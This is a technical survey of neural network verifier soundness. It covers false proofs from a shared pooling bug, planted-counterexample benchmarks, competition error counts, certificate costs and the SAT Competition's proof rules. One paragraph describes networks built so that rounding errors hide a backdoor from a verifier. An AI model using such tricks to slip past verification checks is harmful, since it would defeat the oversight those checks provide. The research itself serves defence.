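An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the mean of the values at each position. The stride is how far the window moves each time. The library auto_LiRPA, which computes limits for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, was written as if the stride always equaled the window size. When they differed, it computed wrong limits without warning. Its developers fixed the bug using the test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their tool works with part of Gurobi, but nobody has found the exact cause.

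Cross-checking verifiers can miss errors when the verifiers share code. The pooling bug made two of the leading verifiers give the same false answers because they use the same library, so comparing them would have made those answers look more trustworthy.

False proofs can also distort rankings, because they make a verifier look more capable than it is. On the ordinary instances for the pooling networks, α,β-CROWN claimed to prove 70 to 75%, while PyRAT and Marabou proved none. The 2023 version of Marabou claimed to prove every ordinary vision-transformer instance, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none. Marabou had already reported proofs for the whole vision-transformer benchmark at VNN-COMP 2023, where no participant had found a counterexample, and the result later turned out to be unsound.

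### How much a clean result is worth

No verifier gave a false proof on the 137 planted counterexamples in plain ReLU networks without pooling. Existing certificate formats cover roughly these networks, but the known bugs were in newer or less common layers. Average pooling would be easy to add to a certificate because it is linear and only adds equations. A checker that read the stride correctly would then have rejected all the false proofs that average pooling caused. Tanh and transformer layers need new kinds of reasoning steps, which checkers would also have to support.

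The clean result on ReLU networks is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested them on four of these networks. In one version, they made the verifiers discard a random share of the new cases after each split, which makes a branch-and-bound tool severely unsound. The verifiers gave no false proof on the benchmark until that share reached 38 to 45%, depending on the network and tool. In another version, they shrank the input region and the limits on hidden neurons, and had to shrink them by 26 to 50% before a false proof appeared.

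A rough calculation suggests why. If every split makes two cases and the tool loses a share $\beta$ of them, the number of open cases changes by a factor of

$$2(1-\beta)$$

per round, apart from those that the verifier manages to close. With $\beta = 0.3$ the factor is 1.4, so the cases keep multiplying and the tool runs out of time. It has lost a large part of the problem, but it never says unsat, and so the test has nothing to catch. Only when $\beta$ gets near one half does the search die out and return a false proof. On easier problems the same bug could do its damage much sooner. A certificate checker, by contrast, would reject the proof over a single missing case.

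The planted counterexamples also stop being useful once attacks improve enough to find them. VNN-COMP has its own version of SoundnessBench, with different networks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 instances in 2025 and for 45 of 60 in 2026, so those instances no longer test its proofs. Zhou and colleagues expected this and recommend retraining the networks against each new attack.

### Formulas with known answers

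Another way to know the right answer is to build the network from an already solved problem. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester did this for the SAT ReLU benchmark, as Ladner and colleagues describe. The benchmark starts from 100 random logical formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable, each with 2 to 100 true-or-false variables and up to five times as many clauses. Every clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", and a formula is true only when all its clauses are true.

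Each formula becomes a network with one hidden layer. A simple encoding of the right size works as follows. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "p or q or not r" fails only when $p = 0$, $q = 0$ and $r = 1$, and for values of 0 and 1 the neuron

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(r - p - q)$$

outputs 1 in exactly that case and 0 otherwise. If the first output is 1 minus the sum of all such neurons, it reaches 1 only when every clause holds. The verifier could cheat by setting variables to one half, so the network needs a second output that adds up

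$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$$

over all variables. This is zero when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A counterexample is then an input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, and one exists only if the formula is satisfiable.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 instances correctly. CORA got 99 right and made one error, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic baseline tool, made 14 errors. A perfect score is weaker evidence of soundness than the balanced design suggests, because only the satisfiable half can expose a false proof, and a good attack can solve that half without proving anything. The unsatisfiable half mostly measures whether a tool can finish a proof at all.

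### What the competition's error counts mix

VNN-COMP also publishes a count of incorrect results for each tool. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives two counts. In the first, a counterexample is valid only if it violates the property with no tolerance when the organisers run it. The second allows a tolerance of one millionth. The table shows the main track, without SobolBox, whose unsat answers are unsound by design.

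| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, small tolerance | 2026 | Where the 2026 errors occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| vibecheck | – | – | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 | |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 | |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 | safeNLP 54, three others 4 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 | Distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
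| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| Agate | – | – | 955 | 17 benchmarks |

These counts combine two different mistakes. Some are false proofs, where a verifier answers unsat but another tool's counterexample refutes it. Others are sat answers with a missing or invalid counterexample. Requiring certificates would not help with invalid counterexamples, which are already easy to detect.

Agate's results show how misleading the total can be. Its sole author, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that formats counterexamples for output made them invalid. None of Agate's counterexamples were accepted in the main track. On the nn4sys benchmark, Agate received an error even though no tool had a valid counterexample, so that error cannot be a false proof. Most of the 955 are probably of the same kind.

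NeuralSAT's jump from 5 errors to 94 probably has a similar explanation. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of its code. On safeNLP, a benchmark of 1,080 sentence-classification problems, it had 645 correct counterexamples and no errors in 2025, then 573 correct counterexamples and 86 errors in 2026. Between the two competitions, the organisers stopped accepting counterexamples that lie slightly outside the allowed input region. Most likely, NeuralSAT found the counterexamples and the stricter check rejected 86 of them. nnenum also went from no errors on this benchmark to 54, although its code had changed. NeuralSAT's eight errors on SoundnessBench are more worrying because that benchmark is designed to provoke false proofs, but the totals don't show whether these errors were false proofs.

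The 2025 figures are more informative about false proofs. When the organisers introduced the small tolerance, each tool's number of accepted sat answers stayed the same, and its number of accepted unsat answers fell by exactly as much as its errors rose. The additional errors are therefore all unsat answers that a borderline counterexample contradicts: 12 from NeuralSAT, 18 from CORA, 19 from NNV and 2 from PyRAT. Without the tolerance, the competition had credited α,β-CROWN with counterexamples to all 50 SoundnessBench instances, while also crediting NeuralSAT and CORA with proving 12 and 18 of them.

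The most striking case is NNV, which came first on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. It was credited with proofs for 190 of 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN had 129 correct answers of both kinds. With the tolerance, NNV came last. Its developers say that one of its methods for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may be the reason.

Some of these contradicted proofs may still be right. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample can break a property on one machine and not on another because of rounding. Ladner and colleagues add that loosening a property slightly can create a counterexample where the original has none. They therefore decided that, for 2026, a counterexample whose outputs break the property only within a tolerance does not count against another tool's unsat answer. This is fair to the tools, but it means some false proofs will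 no longer appear in the table.

### Are the errors frequent enough?

α,β-CROWN had 3,164 correct answers and one error in the main track in 2026. Taken at face value, that is an excellent record and a strong argument against making everyone produce certificates.

But other tools had few chances to expose a false proof by α,β-CROWN, because they had to find a counterexample that its own attack had missed. There cannot have been many of those, since α,β-CROWN found at least as many counterexamples as any competitor on every main-track benchmark except TinyImageNet, where vibecheck found one more. False proofs are even harder to expose on some benchmarks. The designers of the vision-transformer benchmark removed instances for which they could find a counterexample, and warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. In 2026 ACT, which came tenth overall, received credit for proving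 all 200 of that benchmark's instances, against 123 for α,β-CROWN, and was charged with no errors. ACT's method may suit transformers unusually well, or this may be a repeat of Marabou's result in 2023. The scores are consistent with both.

SoundnessBench does not give the share of false proofs in practice either. It measures how often a verifier says unsat when a counterexample exists, whereas a reader of a paper wants to know how often a counterexample exists when the verifier has said unsat. Suppose a share $h$ of the inputs that survive attacks have a hidden counterexample. If the verifier "proves" a share $q$ of these and a share $p$ of the truly robust ones, the share of its proofs that are false is

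$$\frac{hq}{hq + (1-h)p}.$$

If $q = 0.05$ (about α,β-CROWN's rate before the fix), $p = 0.5$ and $h = 0.02$ (an illustrative value), roughly one proof in 490 is false, which would hardly change a certified accuracy.

This average hides the fact that bugs are not spread evenly. For most networks $q$ may be zero, but it can be close to 1 for a network whose pooling layer triggers a bug. If a bug makes the verifier prove everything, $p$ and $q$ are both 1, the share of false proofs is $h$, and a "proof" gives no more evidence of robustness than the failed attack that came before it. This might not matter much for a benchmark score, but it matters more to a manufacturer that relies on one network, because the tool's overall error rate is a poor guide to its error rate on that network.

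Leading verifiers have given false proofs, sometimes many at once. But there is little evidence either way on whether mature tools err often on plain ReLU networks.

### Attacks on the verifier and checks on its limits

Besides accidental bugs, a verifier may face a network designed to deceive it. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) built such networks for MIPVerify, a tool that was supposed to give exact answers. They used very large weights so that rounding errors inside the verifier erased a smaller quantity that mattered, much as a 1 can be lost when a computer adds it to $10^{16}$. They could add a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the network's answers, to any network, and the verifier missed it. A tiny random change to the weights defeated this attack, but they expected others to be possible.

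Ordinary test suites offer little protection against an attacker who builds the network after seeing the verifier. An exact checker offers more, because a false claim about the ideal network has no valid certificate, whatever weights the attacker chooses.

Newer testing methods check a verifier's intermediate results rather than its final answer. ACT includes one such method, by Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui (2026). It runs the network on sample inputs and compares each neuron's actual value with the limits that the verifier computed. A value outside its limits proves that the limits are wrong, even if the robustness claim is true. In the earlier example, a bug records an upper limit of 0.1 for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with $x$ between −1 and 1. A random $x$ has a 45% chance of exposing the error, so ten samples almost always will. The same check should quickly catch a gross error like the pooling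 bug, but it would be less effective against a verifier that loses cases, or against limits that are wrong only for very rare inputs.

When a test fails, DelBugV, a 2023 tool, can shrink the network to a small one that still triggers the bug. This saves developers a lot of searching, but Zhou and colleagues point out that someone has to find the failing case first.

### What testing and certificates each catch

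Testing takes little effort and works with any verifier. SoundnessBench has 466 instances, including the ordinary ones, so a full run at 100 seconds each takes at most 13 hours, and developers do not need to change their tool. Zhou and colleagues cite this as an advantage over proof-producing verifiers, which they describe as tied to one specific tool. Their objection was stronger in 2024, before Duong and colleagues added certificates to NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. Certificates still require work on every verifier, a checker that can handle every layer, and extra computation for every answer.

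Testing has also found more wrong answers so far than checking certificates has. It uncovered the pooling bug and Marabou's false proofs. The Marabou certificate experiment described earlier found faulty evidence but no wrong answers.

A certificate lets people check the specific answer they want to use. A test result covers only one version of a tool on a fixed set of networks, and a later change to the tool can introduce a new bug. Testing also helps least on the hardest problems, where only one verifier gets an answer and nobody else can confirm or refute it. Even then, a checker can reject a false proof without anyone knowing a counterexample.

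The tests would still be needed with certificates, because a checker can contain bugs too. For example, if the checker and the verifier used the same faulty code to read a pooling layer, the checker could accept a false claim about the real network. Instances with planted counterexamples are well suited to finding such bugs. Developers could run deliberately broken verifiers on them and pass the resulting certificates to the checker, which should reject every one.

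## Measured costs of producing and checking certificates

If certificates were required, verifiers would need time to record their search and memory to store the certificate, someone would have to run the checker, and verifiers would fail on some problems they could otherwise handle. Researchers have measured all four effects, though mostly for small networks and mostly with Marabou, which is far from the fastest verifier.

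### Recording time

In 2022, Isac and colleagues measured how much recording certificates slows Marabou down. They tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance. On the 113 queries that Marabou answered unsat, recording added 5.7% to the running time on average. The increase is small because the search itself produces the Farkas vectors.

The 5.7% doesn't include the effect of turning off the features that Isac and colleagues could not yet record. Those features are meant to save time, so turning them off may well add more time than the recording does. Desmartin and colleagues also turned off one group of ReLU deductions for their tests, and they describe those deductions as key to handling larger queries.

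Duong and colleagues timed verification, recording and checking together in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, so there is no separate figure for the overhead of recording in APTP, the format that lists only the splits. They call that overhead minimal, which is plausible for so short a record.

### Certificate size and how to reduce it

In a 2025 study, Isac and colleagues found that Marabou's certificates for ACAS Xu contained about 302,000 vectors on average. Each vector has one number per equation, or about 600 numbers for these networks. At eight bytes per number, an average certificate would take up roughly 1.5 gigabytes. Many of the numbers are zero, so the real size can be smaller, but the verifier has to keep the certificate in memory while it searches.

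Many of the vectors justify lemmas, which are tighter limits that Marabou derives during verification. Many of these lemmas turn out to be useless, and Isac and colleagues remove them in three steps.

1. When a leaf closes, the program works out which limits its Farkas vector relies on. If a lemma supplied one of those limits, the leaf depends on the lemma. The program then traces what the lemma itself depends on, and so on back to the original query.
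2. It looks for lemmas that the leaf can do without. Suppose the largest possible value of the combined equation is −2, and a lemma helped by lowering the upper limit of one variable from 1 to 0. If that variable has coefficient 1, dropping the lemma raises the total to −1. This is still below zero, so the contradiction survives and the lemma can go.
3. Once the search has left the part of the tree where a lemma applies, the program deletes the lemma if nothing has used it.

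The order of removal matters in the second step. One version starts with the lemmas that contribute least, which removes as many as possible from each vector. Another version, called "global", starts with the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas, in the hope that those other lemmas will become unnecessary too.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks, with one processor per run. They allowed 5 hours and 16 gigabytes of memory for ACAS Xu and CORA, and 2.5 hours and 2 gigabytes for the rest. The table shows averages over the queries that every version solved, before and after minimisation with the global version.

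| Benchmark | Vectors per certificate | Verification time (seconds) | Checking time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 302,021 → 53,145 (−82%) | 266 → 288 (+8%) | 66.4 → 8.2 (−88%) |
| cersyve, control systems | 163,592 → 51,493 (−69%) | 87 → 105 (+20%) | 13.8 → 2.8 (−80%) |
| CORA, handwritten digits | 49,202 → 11,550 (−77%) | 1,278 → 1,406 (+10%) | 1,633 → 365 (−78%) |
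| MaxLeaky, wine types | 55,343 → 34,847 (−37%) | 60.9 → 60.0 (−1%) | 2.7 → 1.9 (−29%) |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,027 (−69%) | 0.55 → 0.59 (+7%) | 0.32 → 0.11 (−66%) |
| safeNLP, sentences | 55,067 → 10,063 (−82%) | 14.7 → 15.9 (+8%) | 5.9 → 1.0 (−84%) |

Certificates shrank by 37% to 82%, and checking time fell by roughly 30% to 88%. Verification took 7% to 20% longer on every benchmark except MaxLeaky. This increase adds to the time already spent recording certificates, because the "before" version of Marabou also produced them.

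Some of the gains come mainly from the new data structures rather than from removing lemmas. When Isac and colleagues ran Marabou with these structures but without the minimisation, the certificates stayed the same size, but checking became 30% faster on ACAS Xu and 32% slower on safeNLP. Differences this large from programming choices alone suggest that a carefully engineered tool could noticeably improve on the current figures.

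Recording proofs might eventually save some of the time it adds. The dependency analysis shows which facts led to a contradiction, and a verifier could use this to recognise and skip other cases that fail for the same reason. SAT solvers get much of their speed this way. Isac and colleagues propose it for Marabou but have not built it yet.

### Checking time

The ratio of checking time to verification time varies widely, although checking is often described as much faster. In the 2022 experiment on ACAS Xu, the C++ checker seems to have needed about a third of the time that Marabou took to solve the queries. On CORA in 2025, checking took 1,633 seconds and verification took 1,278. Minimisation there added 128 seconds to verification but saved 1,268 seconds of checking.

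Desmartin and colleagues found the opposite extreme when they compared the C++ checker with their formally verified one in Imandra. They used two sets of small networks, one with 137 ReLUs that predicts vehicle collisions and one with 32 ReLUs that steers a robot. Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates. The average times per query were:

| | Marabou solving the query | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
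|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions (276 certificates) | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation (180 certificates) | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Desmartin and colleagues report that checking a claim with Imandra takes 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as verifying it with Marabou. Doing both therefore takes 5.6 to 5.8 times as long as verification alone. Imandra is roughly 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker on the first set and 900 times slower on the second.

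Desmartin and colleagues suspect two causes but have not yet measured how much each contributes. Imandra calculates with exact numbers, which can grow to many digits. It also stores vectors as lists, because theorems about lists are easier to prove, but a program has to step through 499 entries of a list to reach the 500th. Other data structures would avoid this and could also skip the many zeros.

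These numbers are an unreliable guide to checking times for larger certificates. The C++ checker took ten times as long on the robot networks as on the collision network, but Imandra took only 8% longer, so most of Imandra's time must depend on something other than the work the C++ checker does. Desmartin and colleagues also left out every certificate of 5 megabytes or more, the ones for which slow checking would matter most, which removed 17 from the first set and 33 from the second.

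Gokavarapu proves that the time to check one vector of fractions exactly grows only in proportion to the number of non-zero entries in the constraints and the length of the fractions. But convolutional networks reuse each weight at many positions in an image, so their constraints have far more non-zero entries than the network has weights. The checker also has to repeat the work at every leaf. If a network's constraints have 10 million non-zero entries and a checker can process a billion per second, each leaf takes a hundredth of a second, and 100,000 leaves take about 17 minutes. If exact fractions make the arithmetic 100 times slower, the same check takes more than a day.

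### Problems that drop out

Averages over solved queries exclude the queries that failed, and many failed on ACAS Xu. Without minimisation, Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 queries in Isac and colleagues' 2025 tests. With the first of the three minimisation steps, it never ran out of memory but ran out of time on 29 queries. The number of solved queries rose from 123 to 151, so at least 28 of the original failures were due to the size of the certificates.

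The versions that remove more lemmas did worse here. The global version, whose results appear in the table above, solved 140 ACAS Xu queries. On safeNLP, where Marabou had only 2 gigabytes of memory, the global version reduced memory failures from 272 to 224 out of 1,080. On MaxLeaky, it solved three fewer queries than Marabou did without minimisation. The best setting depends on whether memory or time runs out first.

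The choice of benchmarks is more informative than any of these numbers, because most of VNN-COMP has no Marabou certificates. Isac and colleagues included all four of the competition's benchmarks that the certificate-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle, which were ACAS Xu, cersyve, safeNLP and part of CORA. Even for CORA, whose network has 1,750 ReLUs, they had to split each claim into nine easier ones, one for each wrong digit.

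### Marabou and APTP on the same problems

Duong and colleagues carried out the only large test that includes both certificate formats. They took 16 networks from existing benchmarks, eight fully connected and eight convolutional, with 64 to 3,920 neurons and up to 1.7 million parameters. For each network they drew robustness claims at random until they had 25 known to hold, which gave 400 problems. Verifying, recording and checking together had to finish within 1,000 seconds. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2025, and the final abstract describes the same benchmark. The detailed results below are from the version submitted for review.

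| | Fully connected (200) | Convolutional (200) | Total (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT with APTPchecker | 186 | 177 | 363 |
| Marabou with its own checker | 69 | 1 | 70 |

This shows that NeuralSAT and APTPchecker together are more capable than Marabou and its checker together. Duong and colleagues present it as evidence that APTPchecker is much more capable than Marabou's checker, but much of the difference may come from the verifiers. NeuralSAT can use a graphics processor, and Marabou's checker could only check problems that Marabou had already solved. Comparing the checkers alone would require timing only the checking, on claims that both verifiers can prove.

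A second experiment is more useful for judging a certificate requirement. Duong and colleagues ran two versions each of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. Each version proved 337 to 400 of the claims, and APTPchecker confirmed 93.7% to 99.4% of its proofs. So on these networks, a strict rule would have rejected 0.6% to 6.3% of a leading verifier's unsat answers, which is a modest loss, at least for people willing to trust Gurobi.

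APTP certificates are much smaller than Marabou's. The best version of α,β-CROWN produced 230 leaves on average, and NeuralSAT produced only 95. The checker must instead do the work that Marabou records in hundreds of thousands of vectors. The number of leaves is a poor predictor of checking time. NeuralSAT's leaves were harder on average, with 601 undecided ReLUs each against 414 for α,β-CROWN, and some certificates with few leaves still failed because Gurobi could not finish the mixed-integer programs in time.

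Two optimisations made APTPchecker much faster and together increased the number of problems it solved by 46%. The first computes tighter bounds to find ReLUs that are always on or always off, which added 36%. The second tries parent nodes so that it can skip leaves, which added 5%. The researchers removed both optimisations before testing the checker with CrossHair, so they have less assurance than the rest of the program.

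Duong and colleagues suggest that developers could use the fastest settings while working on a network and then, once all the claims hold, switch to settings that give many easy leaves. This would suit a manufacturer, who needs certificates only for the final version of a product. It would help less in a competition, where every answer has to be ready within a time limit.

The evaluation of APTP excluded residual networks, which its checker did not support, although the researchers see no obstacle in principle to supporting them. It also excluded ACAS Xu because those networks have so few inputs that verifiers can solve the queries without splitting on neurons, and APTP records only splits on neurons. As a result, nobody has tested APTP on the benchmark for which Marabou's costs are best known.

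### Why a small overhead on Marabou may be a large one elsewhere

The percentages in these studies have different denominators, so they cannot meaningfully be added or ranked. The 5.7% is a share of Marabou's solving time without recording, the 7% to 20% is a share of its solving time with recording, and the 93.7% to 99.4% is a share of the certificates that a verifier produced.

The percentage overhead of recording a certificate also depends on how long the verifier takes without recording. Suppose Marabou takes 250 seconds on a query and recording adds 5.7%, or 14.25 seconds. If a faster verifier solves the query in 5 seconds and needs the same 14.25 seconds to record a certificate, its overhead is 285%. The faster verifier's actual overhead could be much lower, because a verifier that visits fewer cases has less to record, but it can't be determined from Marabou's percentage.

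*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, which runs on graphics processors, can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once. Recording the splits takes only a few numbers per subproblem, but recording a reason for each limit takes far more. With 20,000 subproblems and one four-byte number for each of 3,000 neurons, the verifier would have to copy 240 megabytes off the processor in every round, which could easily become the bottleneck. It could copy much less by recording reasons only for the subproblems it closes.

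Tests of α,β-CROWN have also used larger networks than the APTP tests. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports tests on image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, while the largest network in the APTP tests had 1.7 million.

On the other hand, there is a reason to hope that bound propagation will be cheap to check. To compute a lower limit, the verifier replaces each undecided ReLU with a straight line that lies on or below it. Any line through the origin with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 will do, because

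$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge \alpha x \quad \text{for every } x .$$

α,β-CROWN spends much of its effort adjusting these slopes to get the best limit. A certificate could contain just the final slopes, and the checker would recompute the limit once with them. Bad slopes would give a weak limit but never a false one. The checker would have to control rounding, so some leaves that pass by a tiny margin on the graphics processor might fail.

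George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) have begun to build this kind of checker in TorchLean, a framework for neural networks inside Lean, a programming language and theorem prover. It can check certificates from bound propagation in the style of α,β-CROWN. Graphics-processor code and external solvers can supply results, but their results are untrusted until Lean has checked them. The researchers have tried TorchLean on examples of robustness and control, and on parts of VNN-COMP-style problems. For a certificate requirement, the important test would be to time it on the full VNN-COMP benchmarks.

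### Techniques without cost figures

The cost studies cover networks built from ReLUs and similar piecewise-linear functions. Marabou's certificates can also handle max pooling, which takes the largest value in a window, and leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. Smooth functions such as tanh and sigmoid are harder to certify because verifiers approximate them with upper and lower bounds. Desmartin and colleagues note that Marabou does not produce proofs for those bounds.

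Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN supports a range of functions and architectures, including sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions, recurrent networks and transformers, and the verifier entered every benchmark in 2026. Transformers, the design behind large language models, multiply computed values by each other, which neither a Farkas vector nor an APTP mixed-integer program can express directly. TorchLean formally defines attention, the operation that does this, so certificates for transformers may become possible, but none of the cost studies above includes one.

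Cutting planes are another gap. These are extra linear constraints that hold for the real network but do not follow from the simple relaxation, and α,β-CROWN uses them to get tighter bounds with fewer splits. In a certificate made of Farkas vectors, each cut would need its own proof. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* describes an exact checker for learned cuts, but its evidence consists of worked examples. APTP can ignore the cuts, since Gurobi solves each leaf from scratch. But if the cuts let the verifier stop splitting early, the remaining leaves will be harder for Gurobi to solve.

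New techniques keep adding to what a certificate must cover. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* combines α,β-CROWN with a SAT solver that tracks how the state of one neuron forces the state of another. This took between 0.2% and 6% of the running time and let the verifier prove more claims on all four benchmarks. A full certificate would have to justify each of these implications and the solver's reasoning about them.

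Some verifiers also use Gurobi to solve whole problems. Gurobi, a commercial program, then does the splitting internally, so the verifier has no tree of its own to record. APTPchecker could still attempt such a problem with an empty list of splits, but this would amount to running Gurobi on the same problem again.

The benchmarks also leave out programming time. Isac and colleagues ran out of time to cover all of Marabou, even though some of them had helped write it. For other developers, the programming could take longer than any of the running times measured so far.

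## How the SAT Competition made proofs mandatory

Developers of solvers for pure logic problems began working on this question two decades ago, and their main competition now requires certificates. A SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause of a formula like those behind the SAT ReLU benchmark. If no assignment does, the formula is unsatisfiable. SAT researchers call a certificate of unsatisfiability a proof.

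### Optional tracks, 2005 to 2011

The organisers of the SAT Competition made proofs optional at first, with a separate track in 2005 for solvers that could prove their unsat answers. Van Gelder's *Producing and Verifying Extremely Large Propositional Refutations* reports that only one solver, a version of zChaff, had any success, and that its proofs were extremely long.

These were resolution proofs. Resolution takes two clauses that disagree about one variable, such as "x or p" and "not x or q", and concludes "p or q". A proof repeats this until it reaches the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. Checking is easy because each step can be tested on its own. Van Gelder thought easy checking was essential, and argued that there must eventually be a checker simple enough that people are satisfied with inspecting it themselves.

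Much of the length came from zChaff's procedure for writing proofs, which could take exponentially many steps in the worst case. Fixing it shortened the proofs by several orders of magnitude. The first overhead measurements for a new proof-producing tool can therefore be very misleading, and Marabou's may be too. Resolution proofs still remained large, and Van Gelder's checker later checked some of up to 1,611 gigabytes.

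The 2007 track attracted more entrants, and *Trusting SAT Solvers / Proofs* (Biere, 2022) lists further proof tracks in 2009 and 2011. All of them were optional. Under the SAT Competition's 2011 rules, Main track solvers had to print a solution when they answered sat but did not have to print a proof when they answered unsat.

Meanwhile there was growing evidence that solvers made mistakes. *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Parallel SAT Solver Portfolios with Clause Sharing and Inprocessing* (Philipp, 2016) counts five solvers that returned incorrect results in the 2007 competition and three in 2009. In 2010 Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere found bugs in nearly all SAT solvers by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of random inputs (Fleury, 2024, *SAT solvers*). The competition's own problems had evidently failed to expose many of these bugs.

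### Checking a learned clause

In 2013, for the first time, the organisers required proofs from sequential solvers in the tracks for unsatisfiable problems (SAT Competition, 2013). Entrants could submit resolution proofs or use a format based on reverse unit propagation (RUP), which requires much less of the solver.

Most leading solvers work by clause learning. They guess values for some variables, follow the consequences until a clause fails, and record a new clause that rules out the guesses responsible. A RUP proof lists these learned clauses in order, without explaining how each was derived. The checker has to confirm each one by unit propagation, which applies the rule that when all but one of the parts of a clause are false, the remaining part must be true.

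Heule and Biere, in *Satisfiability Solvers*, use a formula with six clauses, where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or":

$$\text{(1)}\; \neg b \vee c \qquad \text{(2)}\; a \vee c \qquad \text{(3)}\; \neg a \vee b$$
$$\text{(4)}\; \neg a \vee \neg b \qquad \text{(5)}\; a \vee \neg b \qquad \text{(6)}\; b \vee \neg c$$

The proof has three lines: ¬b, c, and the empty clause. To check the learned clause c, the checker assumes c is false and searches for a contradiction.

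1. With c false, clause (1) forces b to be false.
2. Clause (2) forces a to be true.
3. Clause (3) needs a to be false or b to be true, and neither holds.

So c must be true, and the checker adds it to the list. It confirms ¬b in the same way. If b were true, clause (4) would force a to be false, and clause (5) would fail. Once ¬b and c are on the list, clause (6) cannot hold, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

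The checker sets a variable only when a clause forces its value, so it needs at most about one step per variable to check each learned clause. The slow part is finding which clause forces the next value, because a real solver learns thousands of clauses per second.

### Why DRAT won over resolution

The SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2013) describes a trade-off between two kinds of proof. Resolution proofs are fast to check, but they might not fit in the 100 gigabytes of disk space available, and it is hard to make a solver produce them. RUP proofs are usually small, and adding them to a solver typically takes only ten lines of code, but they can be slow to check. Every participant in 2013 chose a format based on RUP, according to *Certified UNSAT* (2014).

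Heule and Biere explain why resolution proofs were so unpopular. Solvers shorten the clauses they learn, and describing the shortening as a series of resolution steps takes several changes to the program. A RUP proof needs only the shortened clause. Users of MiniSat and Glucose, two well-known solvers, could download a patch that added RUP proof output.

One weakness of RUP was slow checking. Solvers throw away most of the clauses they learn, while a RUP checker has to keep them all and search an ever longer list. The most popular format of 2013 also records deletions, so that the checker can drop the same clauses.

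In 2014 the organisers accepted only one format, DRAT, which keeps the deletions and adds a more powerful kind of step. *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) lists ease of output as the first design goal, so that many solvers would support the format, and compactness as the second.

The new step covers clauses that do not follow from the formula. Suppose the only clause is a ∨ b and the solver adds ¬a ∨ ¬b. This rules out the solution where both variables are true, so a RUP checker would reject it. But the addition is safe, because switching a to false in that solution satisfies both clauses. To test for this kind of repair, a DRAT checker takes one part of the new clause, here ¬a, and uses unit propagation to confirm that the switch cannot break any clause containing the opposite, a. Such a step may remove solutions, but it cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable,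 so a proof of unsatisfiability can safely use it.

Solvers benefit from this. In one of Heule and Biere's examples, a solver uses a new variable f to replace six clauses (a ∨ d, a ∨ e, b ∨ d, b ∨ e, c ∨ d and c ∨ e) with five (f ∨ a, f ∨ b, f ∨ c, ¬f ∨ d and ¬f ∨ e). In DRAT, this takes five lines to add the new clauses and six to delete the old ones, but they saw no clear way to write it as a resolution proof. A solver that uses this technique won the Main track in 2023.

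DRAT splits the work between tool and checker in roughly the same way as APTP does for neural networks. The tool records what it did, and the checker works out why that was valid. The split works better in DRAT because the checker can test each step with unit propagation, which is fast in theory and in practice, while a single leaf of an APTP certificate can leave Gurobi with an NP-hard problem.

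### When the rule reached the Main track

Accounts give at least three different starting dates for the Main track's proof requirement, but the rules of each year resolve the disagreement. In 2013 and 2014, the requirement covered the tracks for unsatisfiable problems. The 2016 competition no longer had such tracks, and Balyo, Heule and Järvisalo (2017) report in *SAT Competition 2016* that an unsat answer in the Main track counted only with a valid DRAT proof. Philipp (2016) describes the same requirement.

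The SAT Competition's *Description of Tracks* (2018) already required proofs from everyone in the Main track, and SAT Race's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* (2019) has the same rule. The date 2020 comes from the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020), where the organisers wrote "This year we will require" proofs. They used the same sentence in 2021, so they were probably copying it from one year's page to the next. Biere's talk dates the Main-track rule to 2013, which fits the tracks for unsatisfiable problems.

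| Year | Proofs of unsat answers |
|---|---|
| 2005, 2007, 2009, 2011 | Optional, in a separate track |
| 2013 | Compulsory in the sequential unsat tracks, in resolution or RUP-based formats |
| 2014 | Compulsory in the same tracks, in DRAT only |
| 2016 | Compulsory in the Main track, in DRAT |
| 2023 | Compulsory in the Main track, with a choice of verified checkers |
| 2024 | As in 2023, but an incorrect proof disqualifies the solver |

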